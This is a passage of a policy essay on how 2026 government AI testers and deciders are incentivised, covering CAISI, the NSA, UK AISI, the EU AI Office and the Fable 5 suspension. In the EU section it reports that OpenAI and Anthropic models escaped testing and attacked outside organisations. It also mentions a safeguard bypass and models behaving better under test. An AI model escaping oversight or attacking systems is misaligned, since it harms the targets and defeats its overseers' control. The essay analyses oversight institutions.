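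This could mean that the FAA's vigilance is fading or that Boeing has improved, and the sequence of events alone doesn't show which. The inspector general's recommendations are better evidence. The FAA accepted all 14 in February 2021, and two were still open in June 2026. One would update the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft models. The other would require the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new model to document its approvals. Both directly address how the FAA came to approve MCAS. Changing aviation rules takes years, so the delay doesn't prove that the FAA has lost interest, but public attention evidently didn't make it finish the most relevant reforms quickly.

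NASA stopped flying the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger and reorganised its safety work. In the decade before the loss of Columbia in February 2003, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to pay for the Space Station while keeping up the launch schedule. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept this, as they had with the booster joint. *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (Heimann, 2005) uses the two accidents to illustrate "cycles of failure", in which political and organisational pressures lead an agency back to disaster.

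The budget and the tolerance of foam are better evidence for such a cycle than the accidents. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, with 87 safe missions between the two losses. If every flight had carried the same risk, equal to that overall loss rate, a run of 87 safe missions would still have had about a 27% chance, so the accident record can't show that the shuttle became safer after Challenger and then more dangerous again.

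Companies seem to go through a similar cycle. UT Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes research by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, who found that a serious error makes a firm concentrate on safety at the expense of efficiency and innovation. The effect weakens over time as the firm returns its attention to other goals. This helps explain the behavior of the firms that inspectors oversee, but regulators face different pressures.

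Bank supervision provides more direct evidence about regulators. Allen Berger, Margaret Kyle and Joseph Scalise studied American supervisors after the savings and loan crisis and found modest support for the idea that they were tougher from 1989 to 1992 and more lenient in the boom from 1993 to 1998. The changes affected the ratings of only about 3% of banks, a much smaller shift than accounts of regulators swinging between extremes would suggest.

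The FDA's caution after thalidomide lasted much longer than NASA's, about three decades. Congress had written the new standard of proof into law, whereas NASA's managers could accept a known fault without a change in the law.

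## Who tests AI for governments and what their jobs reward

Of the main government bodies that test advanced AI models in America and Europe, only the European Union's AI Office has powers set by legislation. The others depend on executive decisions, which a president or minister can quickly reverse, and on AI companies agreeing to share their models. The FDA and the FAA examined products and also decided whether people could use them, but in AI these two jobs mostly belong to different people. A *tester* measures what a model can do and reports the result, while a *decider* can block, restrict or release it.

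The US Commerce Department runs a testing centre that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026, a presidential order gave a separate testing job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and code-breaking, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

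| Body | What it examines | Can it block a release? | How it gets models | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Capabilities and security risks | No | Companies volunteer them | Commerce Department, and reportedly a White House office |
| NSA, CISA and Treasury | Hacking ability, by a classified test | No | Companies volunteer them | The president, through department heads |
| UK AISI | Capabilities and risk of misuse | No | Companies volunteer them | British ministers |
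| EU AI Office | Whether companies obey the AI Act | Not beforehand, but the Commission can order a withdrawal later | It can demand access | European Commission, with appeal to the courts |

### When to warn

A tester who can't refuse approval has no approval threshold, but still chooses how hard to look and when to raise the alarm. Suppose a missed danger would cause the tester trouble worth m, and a false alarm trouble worth f. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, keeping quiet costs the tester pm on average and warning costs (1 − p)f. A tester who cares only about their own career will warn when:

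p > f / (m + f)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad for the tester as a false alarm, the tester warns whenever the risk exceeds 10%. If the two are equally bad, the tester warns only when the risk exceeds 50%.

Separating testers from deciders should make f smaller. An FDA reviewer who wrongly refuses a drug has caused the delay, but a tester who wrongly warns about a model can point out that someone else chose to hold it back. If the decider ignores the warning and nothing happens, most people will forget it. A tester who misses a danger can't shift the blame this way. If these were the only incentives, AI testers would warn too readily, and deciders would learn to discount their warnings. The prediction changes if a warning annoys someone who controls the tester's access to models, current job or next job.

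### CAISI's money, leaders and silence

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Its early agreements with the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for making test results public. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

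CAISI's staff seem to have had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about AI releases. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" when the administration restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. The Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to.

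The staff have also watched their directors leave. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the director's job within days in April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, and that an official said it had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its technology. The reported motive is plausible, but the department has not confirmed it.

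Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed this without giving a reason, and an official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In August Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the commerce secretary, citing press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November CAISI still had only an acting director, who also ran its parent institute, NIST.

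CAISI also stopped publishing most of its work. In June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause public reports while the administration carried out the new presidential order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. In July CAISI and UK AISI still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But by November the Associated Press (AP) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the AP that a White House office had recently begun to supervise CAISI informally. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

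The warning formula shows how a halt to publication could make testers more lenient. Outsiders can no longer compare a report with what later happened, so m falls. The developer and the White House still see the report, so f stays the same. Suppose m was nine times f, and outsiders were responsible for eight-ninths of m. Without them, m equals f, and the tester's threshold for warning rises from 10% to 50%. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the White House would be furious with testers who missed a serious danger. Secrecy might make some reports blunter, since a tester can criticise a company without embarrassing it in public.

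Members of both parties have objected to the silence. Khanna is a Democrat, and Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a June letter to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Both criticised the officials who imposed the halt, so their letters do not make a tester more likely to suffer for missing something. Some people think CAISI's move closer to the White House could bring it more prominence and money, but critics told the Associated Press they feared officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

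Under Leaver's formula, cutting a term from four years to three months would raise the weight an official places on reputation from about 3.6 to about 16. Leaver designed the formula for commissioners with fixed terms, so 16 is only a rough guide to how a CAISI director would think. Still, someone who will need another job by the summer has little reason to offend potential employers. Junior staff may feel less secure too. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reported that the administration removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal workers in June. If that group includes CAISI's testers, their superiors can now dismiss them much more easily.

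If the staff believe the Post's account of Burns, they have reason to think that a link to an unpopular company can end a government job. That gives them a reason to avoid looking friendly to whichever company the White House dislikes at the time, and perhaps to avoid looking hostile to the ones it likes, but no general reason to be lenient or strict. These incentives could exist even if the account is wrong, because they depend on what the staff believe.

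### The security agencies and the 30-day window

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which include finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

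The window comes before a limited early release to partners, and public release may be much later, although news reports often describe this as a review before release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered five would be within the terms. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. The order covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The section does not authorise the government to require a licence or clearance before a developer releases a model.

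The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly or the review is too short. Outsiders have had trouble judging these risks. CBS News (2026) reported that the administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

The order has the NSA's director set the threshold after consulting other officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this as letting the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. The danger is that the NSA will mistake a flaw in its test for a good result. Suppose the test detects 70% of dangerous models. The other 30% pass, and the NSA records them as correctly cleared because it has only its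 own test to go by. If someone else checked the same models with an equally good, independent test, only 9% of the dangerous ones would pass both, which is why the federation wants outside assessors. Secrecy also means that few people will ever know whether a particular NSA analyst was right, which removes much of the bias in Leaver's model but also much of the incentive to work hard in Holmström's.

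The NSA also uses these models. Mitchell cites a report that it was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview when only about 40 organisations had access. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Because designating a model as covered brings an invitation to share it with the government, the NSA has some reason to set the threshold low and designate many models. This would look like excessive caution, but it wouldn't by itself delay a public release.

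CISA has a different problem, a shortage of staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The studies of patent examiners and food inspectors suggest that overworked officials do whatever takes the least effort. In AI testing, the easiest thing to do is raise no objection, because a company can release its model unless someone gives it a reason not to. The shortage should therefore weaken the testing, whatever the testers think about risk.

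### UK AISI and its dependence on invitations

Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the world's best-funded government AI body of its kind, but its funding did not secure it access to American models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported that the request came from Cairncross's office, and a British official confirmed it, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

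On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that companies could again give Britain early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented when *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, repeated the report.

The episode shows how easily access can disappear, but it isn't evidence that companies punish harsh testers. A senior American official explained the request by saying "they're American companies", and gave no hint that UK AISI's findings had caused it. Still, a tester who wants to keep access may soften what they publish, even without career worries. Suppose UK AISI tests four models a year from one company, and each round of private testing leads to fixes that prevent 10 units of harm, or 40 units a year. Publishing a damning result about one model would prevent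 another 3 units, but with a 10% chance that the company withdraws for a year. The expected loss is 0.1 × 40, or 4 units, which is more than the 3 units gained, so a tester who cares only about the public should keep the result private.

This would mislead anyone who relied on the published reports, and from outside it would look like deference. Testers' incentives are different for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withhold access. The joint report on Kimi K3, one of these models, was blunt. That fits the idea that testers are franker when they have no access to lose, but Kimi K3 may have had worse safeguards, and American officials had their own reasons to publicise a Chinese model's faults. A fairer test would compare UK AISI's public statements about open and closed models that did equally badly in private testing.

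Developers may also want a tester with a reputation for honesty, since praise from a lenient one is worthless to them. OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in June, and after the publication halt it again spoke in support of the centre, asking for it to get more money. A company that thinks this way would be slow to cut off a tester over one unwelcome report, though it would probably still prefer to hear the bad news privately.

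### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It resembles a food inspectorate more than a drug regulator, because companies don't need its approval to release a model. But once a model is on the European market, the Commission can demand documents and access to the model, evaluate it, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A company therefore can't escape scrutiny by refusing to cooperate, unless it stays out of the European market.

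The first cases concern AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reported that lawyers disputed how far the law applies.

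The European Commission had not opened formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic by early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that they could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, which is the main legal difficulty, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

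An official who brings a case on this basis risks losing it publicly in the EU's courts, perhaps years later. An official who decides that the evidence is too thin risks much less, because courts rarely hear about cases that officials never bring. As in Leaver's model, this asymmetry should make the office slow to act. The asymmetry is weaker in these cases because the break-ins are public knowledge, so doing nothing would also attract criticism. The Commission also has less to lose than the US government from being strict with OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies are American. Several of the countries that grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did were in a similar position with Boeing.

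### Pay and the next job

The pay gap between government and industry is much wider for AI testers than it was for patent examiners. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for the great majority of US government workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The cap is roughly $200,000, so those amounts are about $400,000 and $1 million. At $1 million each, ten senior researchers would use up CAISI's whole budget, leaving nothing for computers. Some top researchers also own shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to hire them.

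People move in both directions. Besides Burns, CAISI recruited Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, and UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. These few prominent cases don't show how often ordinary testers move, or whether the prospect affects their work. Tabakovic and Wollmann needed a million patent applications to detect favours to future employers, whereas AI testers work in teams and examine few models.

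The prospect of an industry job should influence AI testers more than usual. There are only a few large developers, so a tester is often examining a potential employer's product. Location should matter too, because patent examiners were more generous to firms in places where the examiners wanted to live. CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, according to NIST's recruitment page, in the same city as OpenAI and Anthropic.

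Whether the hope of a job at an AI company makes testers lenient depends on what those companies look for when they hire. A developer benefits when a tester finds a serious flaw before release and reports it privately, because the developer can then fix it. People who are good at finding flaws are therefore worth hiring, as tough SEC lawyers were. But a developer gains nothing from a tester who says publicly that its model is dangerous. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has reason to look hard for problems and be discreet about them.

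### Which way each body should lean

These incentives suggest who would blame an individual tester for each kind of mistake, and how soon. The last column is a prediction based on the incentives, and evidence about testers' actual decisions could show that it is wrong.

| Testers at | Blame for a missed danger | Blame for a false alarm | Predicted lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The White House and Congress, within weeks of an attack that someone traces to the model | The developer and the White House, within days | Varies with the company's political standing, and mild in public |
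| NSA, CISA and Treasury | Superiors and congressional committees, after an attack | The developer and the White House, within the 30-day window | Many designations, but weak testing where staff are short |
| UK AISI | Ministers and other researchers, within months | The developer, at once, with the next model at stake | Strict in private, mild in public |
| EU AI Office | The press and the European Parliament, within months of an incident | Company lawyers at once, and judges years later | Slow to act until an incident becomes public |

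None of these predictions amounts to the excessive caution that critics found at the FDA. The closest is that a tester who doesn't make the final decision suffers little for issuing a false warning. That effect should be strongest when the tester's reports are public, the developer has to provide its models, and nobody in the tester's government minds bad news. UK AISI partly meets the first condition, and CAISI currently meets none.

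The people who make the decisions have different incentives. In the United States they are a small group of political appointees around the president, and it isn't always clear who is in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doesn't directly oversee AI testing, but Amazon dealt with him when it raised safety concerns about Anthropic. In October, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

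People like these hear about a wrongful delay almost immediately, because the developer knows which model it can't sell and can call the White House. A wrongful approval is harder to trace, because criminals could often have used a rival's model instead. Suppose deciders expect blame for 90% of wrongful delays and 30% of wrongful approvals. If a wrongful approval does nine times the damage of a wrongful delay, the public's threshold for delay is 10% but the deciders' is 25%, which makes the deciders too lenient. Complaints from companies such as Amazon push deciders to be stricter, as would an attack that investigators traced to a particular model. If deciders then expected blame for 90% of wrongful approvals as well, their threshold would fall to 10%, even if the attack gave them no information about the next model.

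## What governments did about AI releases in 2026, and which way they leaned

In June 2026, the US government for the first time forced a company to withdraw an advanced AI model, three days after its release. Officials had apparently raised no objection beforehand, and they let the model return in under three weeks, so they both restricted and allowed the same product.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

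In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. It also cites Washington Post reporting that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

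On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards meant to keep users from its hacking abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). UK AISI had also reviewed the model.

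On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so the complaint could have cost it money. At least five other companies also contacted officials. The White House asked the NSA to help check the finding, and the NSA confirmed that the safeguards could be removed, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

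The next day, at 5:21 pm, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone.

The government's account comes mostly from unnamed officials. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), one called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said that nobody had begged, and that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down without explaining the threat. In his letter, Lutnick also cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other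 countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis plausible but uncertain. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. But people who use a model over the internet never receive a copy of it, and export rules have not traditionally covered that kind of access. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to cover remote access.

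On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 19 days offline. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

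### What testers found and what officials decided

| Date | Testing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | The US government and UK AISI review Fable 5 | US officials raise no objection, according to people close to Anthropic |
| 11–12 June | Amazon reports a bypass, and the NSA judges that the safeguards can fail | Commerce restricts both models |
| 15 June | CAISI researchers discuss the bypass with Anthropic | The controls stay |
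| 26 June | No public test result | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| By 30 June | CAISI tests the old and new safeguards and finds both extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic | Commerce withdraws the controls |

The NSA and CAISI could both be right, because strong safeguards can still have a known way around them. The NSA looked at whether anyone could get past the safeguards, and CAISI looked at how strong they were overall. The public's losses depend most on how much more damage a criminal could do with Fable 5 than with some other tool, and neither finding shows this.

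*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but says it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

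Anthropic had an interest in these results, and the account of CAISI's opinion also comes from Anthropic. But some outsiders reached similar conclusions. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

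Officials described the bypass as far more serious than Anthropic did. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) says that it opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. The two accounts of the demonstration are incompatible, and the government has not published a technical report to support its own. On the available evidence, Anthropic's account of this bypass is more likely to be right, but officials may still have been right to worry about what else might get through.

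### OpenAI's customer list and the August framework

The US government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview period. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had made such a request of an American AI company.

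The preview began two days later with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI complied but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions (Quartz, 2026). The wider launch seems to have come around 9 July.

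In mid-July the administration started a programme called Gold Eagle to find and fix software flaws with private companies. A person familiar with it told CNBC that it would have the White House choose which companies could use new models early. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick had said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

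By 3 August the administration had finalised its voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing, but the presidential order of 2 June had already set a 60-day deadline, so the timing is weak evidence of whether the break-ins sped up the work. In *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), Rozen reports that Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests, and that officials invited Anthropic to a meeting the day after they confirmed the tests were final. The White House official did not say how the government would report results or what it would measure.

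The next known intervention came in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request has reportedly been reversed since. No second order to take down a model had become public by early December.

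### Excessive caution after an alarm

Amazon's call changed the officials' minds within a day. The threshold formula can explain this without assuming that they panicked. A complaint from six large companies makes officials much more likely to be blamed for a wrongful approval, because they can no longer say that nobody warned them. A career-minded official should therefore become stricter after such a call, even if it contains no useful information.

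But the call did contain some information, since even a minor bypass is evidence about the safeguards as a whole. Suppose that before the launch officials thought there was a 5% chance that the safeguards were weak. Suppose testers would find a bypass within three days 90% of the time if the safeguards were weak and 30% of the time if they were strong. By Bayes' rule, finding one raises the chance that they are weak to about 14%. Suppose CAISI then tests the safeguards, and is eight times as likely to declare them strong if they are strong as if they are weak. If it declares them strong, the chance that they are weak falls to about 2%.

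With the 10% threshold used throughout, an official who cared only about the public would have allowed the launch, suspended the model and then restored it. So changing course twice does not prove that officials were too cautious. These probabilities are invented, and the conclusion would change if a bypass were nearly as likely with strong safeguards. Anthropic said at launch that making a model immune to every bypass was probably impossible, so officials should have expected somebody to find one.

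The length of the suspension is harder to justify. CAISI researchers were in the talks by 15 June, and Anthropic says they found both the original and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not say when they reached that view, but if it was in the first week, the rest of the suspension was a wrongful delay by the standard of this example. Before sending the letter, officials could also have asked for a comparison with weaker models, which might have taken hours.

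They also took no action against those weaker models. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. This makes sense if officials feared that further bypasses would expose all of the model's abilities, but not if they were responding to the demonstration itself and other models could do the same things without a bypass.

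### Deference to developers

In 2026 the administration relied on voluntary testing, let AI companies help write the standards and quickly reversed a restriction, as a government that deferred to those companies would. The June order had disclaimed mandatory licensing, and the administration discussed its tests with the companies that would take them. By 30 June Anthropic had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would cover how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to find. These are sensible criteria, but if governments adopt the scale, the companies will have written the test that governments use to decide when to restrict their products.

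The suspension is strong evidence against the view that officials generally defer to AI companies. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to go public, yet officials suspended its newest product for everyone in an afternoon. The quick reversal is weak evidence either way, because a deferential official would have lifted the controls quickly, but so would an official whose tests had shown that the danger was small.

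The American response to the July break-ins fits deference better. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked real companies, whereas Amazon had only shown that Fable 5 might help someone do so. Yet the publicly known response was mainly voluntary tests and meetings. An official who simply reacted to alarming news should have been stricter in July than in June. The comparison is imperfect because the models escaped during testing, which blocking a public release would not have prevented.

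### Political control

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and some officials had attacked the company as "woke". Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls. This looked like punishment to Anthropic's defenders. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the earlier disputes had nothing to do with the decision.

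The administration restricted OpenAI's model too, even though Altman had an easier relationship with officials, which makes a simple vendetta against Anthropic less likely. OpenAI got a request before launch, whereas Anthropic got a ban after launch and a threat of criminal penalties. The gentler treatment could reflect favouritism, but OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to agree to whatever officials asked. One person told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Two companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

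The evidence that officials wanted to control who got the models is stronger than the evidence that they wanted to hurt one company. They approved customers for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, planned to choose early users through Gold Eagle and tried to make British testers wait. By November they had also asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The threshold formula doesn't cover this kind of decision, because in the formula a product is either available to the public or not.

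Officials can serve the public by choosing who gets a model early. If the operators of power grids and banks get it a month before everyone else, they can fix flaws before criminals start looking for them, which reduces the harm from a later release. But officials published no criteria for their lists, so outsiders might be unable to tell whether a list was meant to protect vital systems or reward friends, particularly when nobody named the customers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" without any law, process or oversight.

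Political control therefore explains more of the 2026 record than excessive caution or deference does, though the officials' motives remain unproven. How much weight they gave each kind of mistake seems to have depended on who had complained last. Sacks defended the suspension in June, but on 17 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, he warned that America would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules.

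### Whether this is an "FDA for AI"

Before the order of 2 June, the administration had considered requiring companies to prove that advanced models were safe before releasing them, and one official compared this to drug review. Think tanks that favour lighter regulation objected. Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026) that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, while an AI model's behaviour varies across an almost unlimited range of uses, so no test could certify a model as safe. Lyons adds that large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than new ones, and prefers to let lawsuits discourage carelessness.

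A test can be useful without proving that a model is safe, just as a drug trial is useful without finding every side effect, though Lyons is right that a certificate could create false confidence. Lawsuits also need someone to trace the harm to a product. If a criminal uses one of several similar models to attack a hospital, the victims may never find out which one. But as Lyons points out, Anthropic had withheld the original Mythos from the public without being ordered to, so at least one company had enough reason to be careful.

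In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation predicted that pre-approval would lead to delay and favouritism. Castro compares AI with aircraft, whose safety reviews take the FAA five to nine years, but the suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days. The prediction about favouritism looks more accurate. Castro warned that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could hold up the company's commercial releases, and within weeks the government did so. Castro still supports government testing and wants Congress to give CAISI more money.

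The libertarian Cato Institute concluded after the suspension that the informal system was in some ways worse than the FDA. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody outside knew what had made its model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. This objection is stronger than the one about delay, because officials who must publish their reasons can be penalized for bad ones whether they approve or block a release, while those who give none are accountable mainly to whoever is in a position to complain.

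Daniel Carpenter, whose studies of FDA deadlines and reputation are among the main evidence on drug regulation, also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). The paper defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. By that definition, the United States did not have approval regulation for AI in 2026. Officials had shown that they could impose something like a veto, but no law specified which tests companies had to run or what results would be good enough.

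This helps explain why the delays were short. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments companies must do beforehand, which cost much more than the agency's own decision. Most of the years added to drug development after 1962 also went into trials. If Congress required a long programme of tests for every new model, delays could grow far beyond 19 days even if the officials who read the results were quick and unbiased.

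Carpenter and Ezell also list conditions that hold for drugs and may fail for AI:

- A drug is the same molecule in every pill, but developers and customers can change a model after its release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards, and Fable 5 came back with a new filter. A regulator would have to decide whether it was approving the model, the safeguards or both.
- A failed drug can sit on a shelf and hurt nobody. Someone could steal an unreleased model, and the July break-ins happened before any regulator would have made a decision about release.
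- Drug reviewers know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. AI testers may not be able to list the possible harms, let alone give them probabilities. A model might also behave better during a test than afterwards.
- The FDA can see which companies are developing drugs and when they run trials. AI developers share less, and small or foreign laboratories may escape attention altogether. Washington could not have kept Kimi K3 off the market by writing to an American company.

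Approval regulation might still work for AI. Carpenter and Ezell think some of the conditions for it could develop over time, and that an industry with few large developers would be easier to oversee. They also note that drug regulation falls short of its ideal. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 31% of the follow-up studies they had promised.

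### Who notices a delay

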